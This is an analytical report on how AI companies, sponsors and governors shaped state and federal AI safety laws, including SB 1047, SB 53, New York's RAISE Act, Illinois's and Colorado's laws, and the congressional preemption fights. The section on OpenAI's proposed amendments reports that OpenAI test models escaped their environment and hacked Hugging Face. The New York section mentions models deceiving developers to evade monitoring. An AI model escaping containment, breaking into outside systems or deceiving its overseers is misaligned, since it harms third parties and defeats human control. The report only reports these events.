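An early attempt to study how AI companies influence American policy relied on interviews, because most of the relevant information isn't public. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, asking congressional staffers, academics, think tank staff, grantmakers and others which channels of influence mattered most. They excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

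Agenda-setting, meaning efforts to steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, the industry's influence on academia in 10, and its control over information in nine. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel, but the interviews took place well before the AI super PACs of 2025. One interviewee said that elected officials "kind of have to" meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub, which is another reason to doubt that money explains every meeting.

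These counts measure how many people thought a channel mattered, which may be quite different from how much it changed policy. The interviewees also disagreed about what good policy would be, naming 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy. Their main worry about capture was that it would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Wei and colleagues left out influence by groups other than companies, so their study provides no evidence about the philanthropic funders of AI safety groups.

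Later studies have reported larger numbers without providing better evidence of causation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and the evasion or contested interpretation of existing law. They call the work descriptive and say it doesn't measure how much capture occurs, but they also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their count depends on what reporters chose to cover, and it includes lawbreaking, such as privacy violations, that doesn't necessarily involve influence over legislators.

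Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments sent to federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, then extracted the evidence that each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is a reason to doubt that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material in public comments, but it doesn't show what they provide in private.

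An agency's citation of a comment is also weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them, particularly those from well-resourced groups, apparently to build a record that would stand up in court. Legislators who write AI safety laws don't have to respond to the requests they receive, or even publish them.

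## What did companies get changed in California's AI safety bills?

Legislators rarely leave a public record of what companies asked them to change, but SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, is an exception. In July 2024 Anthropic sent the legislature a detailed list of the changes it wanted. Three weeks later a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors published an item-by-item account of what Wiener had changed. Comparing the two documents shows how much of what Anthropic asked for ended up in the bill.

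### Anthropic's list for SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol (an earlier name for a safety framework) and give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued for large penalties before anyone was hurt. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check the identity of their biggest customers and charge uniform prices. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, and the latter two later sponsored SB 53.

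On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where the bill was pending, and copied Wiener. The company did not support the bill but promised to if the committee made all the changes the company requested. Anthropic wanted the state to let developers write their own safety plans, then hold them liable if a defect in a plan contributed to a catastrophe.

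The bill left the committee in mid-August with many amendments. The table compares eleven of Anthropic's requests with Calvin's account in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and with what the company later reported as refused.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow lawsuits before harm only over a missing or ignored safety plan, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Fines only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk, but the attorney general can still seek court orders under the whole bill | Mostly granted |
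| Make the quality of a company's safety plan a factor in whether it took "reasonable care" | Added, and "reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" throughout | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency only narrow the bill's coverage | Abolished, but the existing agency also issues safety guidance and binding rules for auditors | Partly granted |
| Delete the uniform pricing rule | Deleted | Granted |
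| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Perjury removed, no new criminal liability | Granted |
| Replace deletion of a model as a remedy with secure storage | Bill no longer mentions deletion or full shutdown | Mostly granted |
| Stop expecting developers to specify every test before training | Developers record specific tests before release instead | Granted |
| Treat a modified model as new only above $10 million, or 10 percent of the original cost if that is more | $10 million threshold | Mostly granted |
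| Delete the identity checks on cloud customers | Kept | Refused |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Still 72 hours | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to a developer's own employees and to its safety plan | Contractors stay covered but may use the developer's internal reporting process | Mostly refused |

Anthropic got at least part of what it wanted on eight of the eleven. On false statements, the amendments favored developers more than Anthropic had asked. The company wanted the state to be able to act on a false statement about a safety plan even if no harm followed, but Calvin describes fines that depend on harm or imminent risk. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain.

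The second and third links, from access to proposed text and from proposed text to the bill, are better documented here than in any other dispute over SB 1047 or SB 53. Anthropic sent written proposals to the committee that then amended the bill. But others wanted some of the same changes. Calvin attributes the removal of uniform pricing to feedback from startups as well as larger companies, and describes the $10 million threshold as protection for open-source developers. The clause that ties a company's liability to the quality of its safety plan is the best evidence of Anthropic's own influence, because it was distinctive and the company had presented it as the core of its proposal.

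The first link, from money to access, is missing, since any organisation can write to a committee chair. Anthropic could offer its support without spending money, and support from a company the bill would regulate would have helped Wiener answer the claim that his bill was unworkable. Some of the requests were also sensible technical advice. A training run can last months, and a developer can't know at the start exactly which tests it will need at the end.

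The same tests apply to the bill's sponsors. Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, publicly explained a senator's amendments on the senator's behalf, which is an example of legislative subsidy. Philanthropists had given the center's research nonprofit millions of dollars. Sponsors openly and officially help shape California bills, so the second link needs little proof. But the largest grants went to the research nonprofit rather than the lobbying arm, and Wiener might have chosen the same partners if they had had less money. None of the sponsors' text became law in 2024, so the third link fails.

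### The opponents and the veto

Most of the industry wanted to stop the bill rather than improve it. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules for frontier models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's technological lead. Wiener had started the exchange a month earlier by writing to the firm about its public criticism. Some members of Congress also opposed the bill. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the Assembly for improving it but told the Assembly's speaker that the "underlying construct" still had substantial problems. In all, 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

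*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that the Assembly passed the bill 49–15 anyway. Newsom vetoed it at the end of September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

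That explanation looks incomplete. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 dropped the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophes, the liability that came with it and the outside audits. The state can still seek fines before any harm occurs, but for failures such as not following a published safety framework or not reporting an incident. The dropped parts were probably the most costly to companies, and it is reasonable to suspect that they mattered more to Newsom than the threshold did. But a governor worried about losing California's leading industry could have reached that view without meeting a donor. The opponents asked for a veto and got one, but it remains unproven that any of them bought the chance to argue for it.

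### How SB 53 lost its audits

SB 53 began in 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37–0. That June, the working group of academics and industry experts that Newsom had convened after the veto published its final report. Wiener then drew on the report to add provisions on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

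The working group had recommended third-party assessments of AI developers. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection turned this into a requirement for annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety plans. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to its staff's analysis. The bill as amended on September 5 had no audit requirement, and the committee staff listed its removal first among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

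The clearest account of who took part is the transcript of the September 11 hearing, published as CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener told the committee that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, also described negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. He said the changes brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations, though that can't be true of the change to the audits. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked why the large platforms had taken no position and remarked that Wiener had met with them. Wiener seemed to agree that he had, but repeated that he couldn't speak for them.

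In November, Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute changes, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. So the record shows when the audits were removed and roughly who was negotiating, but not who asked for their removal.

The decision was most likely made in the governor's office. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, and Wiener needed his signature on this one, which gave the administration more leverage than any company had. Some companies surely made their case to the administration. The large developers seem to have had access to Wiener too, but there is no evidence that any of this access depended on money. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, trade associations that had publicly demanded changes, did not get enough to satisfy them and still opposed the bill at the hearing.

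Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the audit requirement was removed, and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." At the hearing, a lobbyist from an outside firm spoke for Anthropic, and another lobbyist spoke for Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation founded by eBay's creator, which also supported the bill. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having wanted the audits removed, but in 2024 it had both criticised binding rules for auditors and described third-party audits as one promising way to regulate a fast-moving industry.

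SB 53 met several of the requests that Wiener had refused in 2024. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, the whistleblower protections exclude contractors, and the identity checks on cloud customers were dropped. The law also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which resembles Anthropic's earlier request to exclude national security operations. These matches are weaker evidence than the ones from August 2024, because a year had passed and many others had joined the discussion. The 15-day limit was already in the July version that MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes, so it did not come from the September negotiations. The European Union's AI Act also sets a 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, so drafters could have taken the number from there.

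Anthropic did not get everything it had argued for. Its 2024 proposal centered on liability for catastrophes, but SB 53 leaves this out, and Wiener summed up his July amendments on social media with the phrase "No liability". In this respect, the bill is weaker than what Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, had proposed. A wish to satisfy Newsom explains the omission better than Anthropic's influence does.

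In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The final law allows the state's emergency services office to accept federal incident reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least as strict, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The law doesn't do the same for European rules or voluntary agreements. OpenAI may have prompted the clause, but many trade associations also wanted state rules to give way to federal ones, and the committee's list of September changes doesn't mention the clause.

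SB 53 passed its final votes 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). By then, companies had obtained some valuable edits, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The sponsors had also kept provisions they cared about, including CalCompute, which carried over from SB 1047. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told the committee that the September amendments had left CalCompute unchanged.

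### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

One of the September 2025 edits limited certain types of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. Under the final definition, a developer's loss of control over a frontier model counts only if someone dies or is injured. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the law did not require OpenAI to disclose the event, and that OpenAI did so on its own initiative. The edit may well have created this gap, since it excluded break-ins that physically injure nobody.

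On August 21 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

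This is a clear case of a developer proposing text, but OpenAI did so in public and didn't need to buy access, so the third link remains unsettled. The legislature's session ended ten days later, which left little time to amend the law that year. Events are enough to explain OpenAI's change of mind. It had just suffered an embarrassing failure, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar ones, and a narrow duty it drafted itself was probably better for the company than a broad one someone else drafted.

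In 2026 OpenAI endorsed California's law on chatbots and children. A year earlier it had argued that state laws would cause confusion and cost too much to follow, and had spoken favorably of a federal moratorium. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategist, Chris Lehane, calls the industry's turn toward state lawmaking "reverse federalism". Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been one of the main donors to Leading the Future, which wants federal rules to override state ones. The two positions are compatible if the company's aim is to help write whichever rules end up applying.

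### Adam's Law

The chatbot law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law in memory of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who took his own life in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It requires operators of companion chatbots, which are AI systems that respond like humans and can meet a user's social needs, to protect users under 18. It deals with harm to individual children rather than mass catastrophe, but the same kinds of companies negotiated over it, and its successive versions show more of the bargaining than SB 53's do.

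OpenAI influenced SB 1119 before the bill was written. Newsom had vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025. Early in 2026 that bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on the subject. They dropped it after other advocacy groups objected, and SB 1119 then set out to "build on the framework proposed in the initiative", according to its staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). Common Sense Media had already worked on the subject for a year, however, so the framework wasn't OpenAI's alone. A company that can afford a ballot campaign also gives legislators a reason to negotiate with it, so money can buy influence without any contribution to a lawmaker.

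Some of the law's words came from the industry's lobbyists. In the spring of 2026 a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill defined harm too loosely and recommended referring to "privacy rights protected by state or federal law" and to discrimination that violates state and federal law. Committee staff passed the suggestion on to the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla. The enacted law uses the first phrase exactly and the second almost exactly, as the successive versions published by CalMatters (2026) show. This is microlegislation that can be traced from the lobbyists' letter to the statute. But the coalition made its case in an ordinary letter to a committee, so this example does not show that purchased access shaped the law. The coalition also wanted a more concrete definition of emotional harm, but Padilla kept the broad one.

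Further amendments on August 28, three days before both chambers voted, removed a general duty to ensure that chatbots pose no unreasonable risk to minors, along with families' right to seek punitive damages. They moved the first audits from July 2027 to January 2029 and let companies send the attorney general a summary instead of having the auditor submit the full report. The attorney general also lost a general power to make regulations under the law. SB 53's final amendments had removed a similar power, along with that bill's audits. Newsom had vetoed a predecessor of each bill, so the similar cuts may reflect what he was willing to sign as much as what any company requested.

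### Did Anthropic get an exemption?

Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations, and that Anthropic "was able to negotiate out of having to abide by the bill" because it doesn't allow users under 18. Her named source on the companies' roles is a spokesperson for OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and it isn't clear whether the claim about Anthropic came from the same source.

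The enacted text supports part of this, though "exempt from most of the law" would be more accurate than "exempt". Most of the law's duties apply only to an operator "who allows child users" once it has determined their age, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law doesn't name Anthropic, so any company that bars minors gets the same treatment. Such a company must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, and prosecutors can sue it if it doesn't. A separate section requires operators generally to have a protocol for conversations about suicide.

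The bill's versions also show that the exemption arrived in two steps.

| Duty of a chatbot company that bars under-18s | June 25 version | August 17 version | August 28 version, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determine users' ages, or treat everyone as a child | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parental controls and other safeguards for children | Yes | No | No |
| Child safety risk assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
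| Independent audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published statement | Full child safety policy | How it checks ages and reduces the risk of physical or financial harm | How it checks ages |

The first step is easy to explain without Anthropic, since parental controls have no purpose on a service that doesn't accept children. The industry coalition complained months earlier that a children's safety bill seemed to cover adults, and committee staff had suggested limiting it to "child users". The second step is more valuable to a company and more debatable, because teenagers get past age limits and an audit could reveal how often. It also fits Forlini's report better because it came at the end of the negotiations.

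Anthropic probably asked for this change, and its request may have determined how far the exemption went. Nobody has published the request, so the only evidence for the second link is one news report, while the third is clear from the text. The evidence that money bought Anthropic's place in the negotiations is weak. The bill's authors had good reason to consult every major chatbot company, and Meta took part in the same negotiations without any reported exemption of its own, though it had spent more than eight times as much as Anthropic on federal lobbying in 2025.

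## What changed in New York, Illinois and Colorado?

Ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the text of the AI safety bill her legislature had passed with California's, and she got most of what she wanted. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 but added the outside audits that California's legislators had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. Colorado's law addresses a different problem, the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Companies there sought and obtained a delay and a rewrite.

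### Cuts before New York's bill passed

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores says he sent the leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and another that December, before he introduced the bill. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, some groups offered "very substantive engagement", while venture capital groups in California sent no real edits and later spent money to defeat the bill. Bores consulted the companies because his bill would regulate them, so they didn't have to buy this access.

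The version introduced on March 27, 2025, published as New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required an annual independent audit and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. It also set fines as a share of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, up to 5 percent for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. When both houses passed the bill on June 12, the audit and the employee protections were gone, and the fines had fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million. The two scales meet at $200 million of spending, so the change favored developers that had spent more than that and was harsher on those just over the bill's $100 million threshold. (A later summary by Davis Wright Tremaine still lists the audit among the act's duties, but the passed text has none.)

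Smaller edits also helped developers. Under the March version, a company could be responsible for harm that someone else inflicted with its model if the company had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the June version, it could be responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a better design or precaution could have prevented it.

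Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that industry groups lobbied unsuccessfully against the bill in the legislature. They did lose the vote, but cuts this large were probably a response to someone's objections. The companies that commented on Bores's drafts are the obvious candidates. Anthropic's staff could have been among the commenters, even though the company had no registered lobbyists in New York yet.

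### The governor's rewrite

New York's legislators usually hold a passed bill until the governor asks for it, and on controversial bills she can wait until the end of the year. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* gives the example of a ban on non-compete agreements, which passed in June 2023 and was requested and vetoed by Hochul on December 22. The RAISE Act waited almost as long. During those six months, access to the governor and her lawyers mattered more than access to any legislator.

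On December 9, Hochul sent the sponsors an edited copy of the bill that replaced the whole text with SB 53, with few changes. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, a source tells Lapowsky the message was "Take it or leave it." Hochul signed the bill ten days later, after legislators agreed to amend it. The table compares the June text with her proposal, as described by Lapowsky and by Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*. The last column gives the final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The New York State Senate published both the June and final texts.

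| Provision | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Enacted, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as Hochul's proposal |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if death is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
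| Is evidence of increased risk enough to require a report? | Yes | Only rarely | Only rarely |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | No special coverage | No special coverage |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, which starts once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and got higher fines for repeat violations. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes two changes to the safety framework. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, whereas California asks how they approach it. New York's framework rules are therefore very close to California's, though Morrison Foerster had called them identical.

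The final text drops the ban on releasing unsafe models, which Bores had defended by comparing AI developers to tobacco companies that kept selling cigarettes they knew caused cancer. It also drops the attorney general's express power to seek a court order against a developer that breaks the law. The revenue test leaves out developers that train large models without revenue, and Transformer gives Safe Superintelligence as an example of a company thought to be doing this. Such a company would have to report incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework.

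The new definition of an incident may matter most. The June bill covered theft of a model's weights whenever the theft gave evidence of increased danger. The enacted law covers it only if someone dies or is injured, the same condition that California's legislators added in September. Gounardes's office had written the June provision to close California's loophole, according to San Francisco Public Press (2026). The enacted law counts an incident without harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

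Some provisions became stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Large developers must disclose their own owners and regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally to the state. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements, and large developers pay its costs. "Watered down" fairly describes the limits on releasing models and the penalties, but the state may end up with more information than the June bill would have given it.

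### Fundraisers on both sides

The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025 and spent more than $100,000 on digital ads, according to Transformer. The industry groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Tech:NYC, a technology industry association, asked New York to copy California's law.

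WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025) reports that industry lobbyists urged Hochul to drop the release ban, which they called vague. Dozens of parents, organized by the Tech Oversight Project, pleaded with her to sign the bill with minimal changes. Public opinion can't explain the rewrite, because polls found 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill, and 73 of the 79 letters legislators received favored it.

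Both sides also raised money for Hochul's reelection. On October 3, Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, and Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and backer of Leading the Future, helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco, according to a New York Times report cited by San Francisco Public Press.

LittleSis (2026), a watchdog group, found at least $202,000 in contributions to Hochul from donors with ties to AI between July 2025 and January 2026. It describes this as money from the AI sector, which obscures what most of these donors probably wanted. Fourteen people on its list gave $195,000 in total. They work in AI safety or policy, at Anthropic or at Coefficient Giving, or take part in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Two OpenAI policy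 executives, two Google employees, Microsoft's president and Meta gave $40,500 in total.

This division isn't exact, since three of the fourteen work at Anthropic. How much Conway and Samuels raised is also hard to establish. According to New York Focus' *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds* (2026), the governor's office has repeatedly refused to release documents identifying who hosts her fundraisers, although the state's advisory body on open records says the documents should be public.

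If contributions had determined the bill's text, its supporters should have done better in December. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that campaign donations "have no impact on government decisions". Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had left the bill on her desk to extract as much as possible from both sides. If so, donors may have paid for her attention without getting the text they wanted.

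The governor would very likely have listened to Samuels even if she hadn't raised money. "Every major tech company is in New York and California", Samuels told WSKG, and a governor who courts AI investment has reason to listen to the companies' association. Conway is more likely to have bought access, because a California investor has no such standing in Albany. But there is no evidence that he proposed specific wording.

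The text of Hochul's proposal also doesn't show who asked for it. The proposal did what Tech:NYC wanted, but a governor looking for a quick and defensible compromise would also have turned to California's law, which another Democratic governor had just signed. Sources told Lapowsky that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. Hochul's proposal didn't follow those preferences, which would be odd if the association had drafted it.

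Hochul's own views are a simpler explanation. She called New York "an AI supportive state", had championed public spending on AI computing, and complained in her signing memorandum that the bill was too vague. Gounardes says her office insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view". He also says the sponsors felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

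One source who saw Hochul's edits guessed that Leading the Future had "scared her". The group had just begun advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress and later lost. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws may have added to the pressure, and Hochul acknowledged that it had become part of her decision. But she proposed the California text two days before he signed the order, when he had only threatened to do so.

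Governor Hochul's preferences and ordinary lobbying can explain the rewrite without purchased access, though fundraising may have helped some people get heard. Industry also influenced New York's law indirectly, through California. Hochul adopted a definition of an incident that California legislators had already narrowed, so companies did not have to seek that change again in New York.

### Illinois keeps the audits

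Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The Daily Herald reports that the House passed it unanimously, that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Latham & Watkins describes the act as modeled substantially on the California and New York laws, so wording it shares with them is weak evidence of who lobbied in Illinois.

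The main departure is the annual outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the timetable. The state disclosure and whistleblower requirements start in January 2027, and the requirements for safety frameworks and audits follow a year later. (The Daily Herald gives the later date for the whole law.)

Legislators in all three states considered audits, but only Illinois kept them. If large developers always used their access to get audits dropped, OpenAI and Anthropic would have opposed the Illinois bill, or at least withheld their support until the clause was gone.

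The companies had several reasons to accept the audit requirement. Anthropic had already spoken well of audits in 2024. Illinois gave developers about eighteen months to prepare, though California's abandoned proposal would have given them much longer. Companies that operate nationwide also benefit from a single set of rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework, and an audit requirement in one of the three states is a modest burden in exchange for that.

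Another possible explanation is that an event changed companies' minds. The most likely event is the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment, but that happened in July, after the Illinois legislature had sent the bill to Pritzker on June 26.

Illinois also had no public contest over the governor's signature. When the House passed the bill, WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that Pritzker said he would sign it. Companies therefore had less reason to seek changes from him than from the governors of New York and California, whose signatures were in doubt. The two developers backed the bill openly, which required no purchased access, and there is no evidence that either wrote or removed a clause.

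### Colorado delays its law, then replaces it

Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated "high-risk" systems that influence important decisions about people's lives, rather than catastrophic risk. It required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care and conduct annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite expressing "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

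The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, but the legislature pushed the date back to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026). After opponents challenged the act in federal court, Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce it over the summer. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the original act before it could take effect and starts in January 2027.

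Colorado's replacement law covers automated tools only when they "materially influence" decisions in areas such as employment and housing. It drops the annual impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it also removes the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the old act's central idea. Companies must still keep records and tell consumers about their use of these tools. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

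Companies had pushed for changes like these. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiations between consumer advocates and people worried about the cost to business, and reports the technology industry's warnings that companies would avoid Colorado. Legislators tend to take such warnings from a large employer seriously, whether or not it contributes to their campaigns.

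A bipartisan legislative committee recommended the new approach, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), which also points to federal pressure. Trump's December 2025 order told the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether state rules against bias force AI models to produce false results, and Colorado's act was an obvious target.

Polis's views are a better-documented explanation for the change in Colorado than Hochul's are for the one in New York, because he recorded his doubts when he signed the original act, two years before its replacement. They can't fully explain the change, since he signed the act anyway and the legislature declined to amend it the following year. The act's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, also changed his mind. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace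 2024 law* (2026) quotes him calling the original "pretty aggressive" and saying he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". His change of mind could reflect two years of lobbying or of trying to work out how companies would comply.

The delay to Colorado's act probably mattered more than any single argument. Until a law is in force, its opponents keep the advantage that Leech and colleagues found for defenders of existing policy, even after losing the vote. The extra months left time for the federal order to take effect, for the lawsuit and for a new legislative session. If the act had started in February 2026, legislators would have been repealing protections that people already had.

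Nothing on record connects the delay or the rewrite to a campaign contribution. The clearest use of money was in court, where a company doesn't need access to lawmakers to make its case. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, brought a challenge that was still pending when Polis signed the replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the challenge could delay the new law as well.

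## Who has shaped the fight in Congress over overriding state AI laws?

A company that dislikes the laws in California, New York and Illinois can ask Congress to override all of them at once. Republican leaders tried to do this twice in 2025, with support from much of the industry and no federal safety rule to replace the state ones, and failed both times. By contrast, small bipartisan groups of House members wrote the 2026 proposals, which would put federal duties on developers.

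### Ten years, then five, then none

In 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" without new AI regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules. Two months later Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. They may have drawn on either proposal or on their own dislike of regulation, and nothing public shows who drafted the clause.

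The House passed the bill 215–214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. The ban was a very large change, but it passed the House the way microlegislation usually does, as one passage in a bill of about a thousand pages.

In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to override state AI laws. Senate rules bar provisions with no real effect on the budget from bills like this one, so Cruz recast the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. After the Senate parliamentarian reviewed it, Cruz applied the condition only to a new $500 million fund. On June 29 he and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the ban to five years. Their version would have exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses,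 unless those laws put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. Critics pointed out that the exception for burdensome laws could cancel the exemption, and Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, with Cruz himself in the majority. The margin overstates the opposition because senators who knew the ban had already lost had no reason to vote to keep it.

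Cruz changed the ban on state AI laws first to satisfy the parliamentarian and then to win over a senator concerned about its effects on children and musicians. Each change left companies that wanted a clean ten-year ban with a weaker text.

### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were circulating language to restore the ban, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They had not released the text. Trump endorsed the effort on social media, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes."

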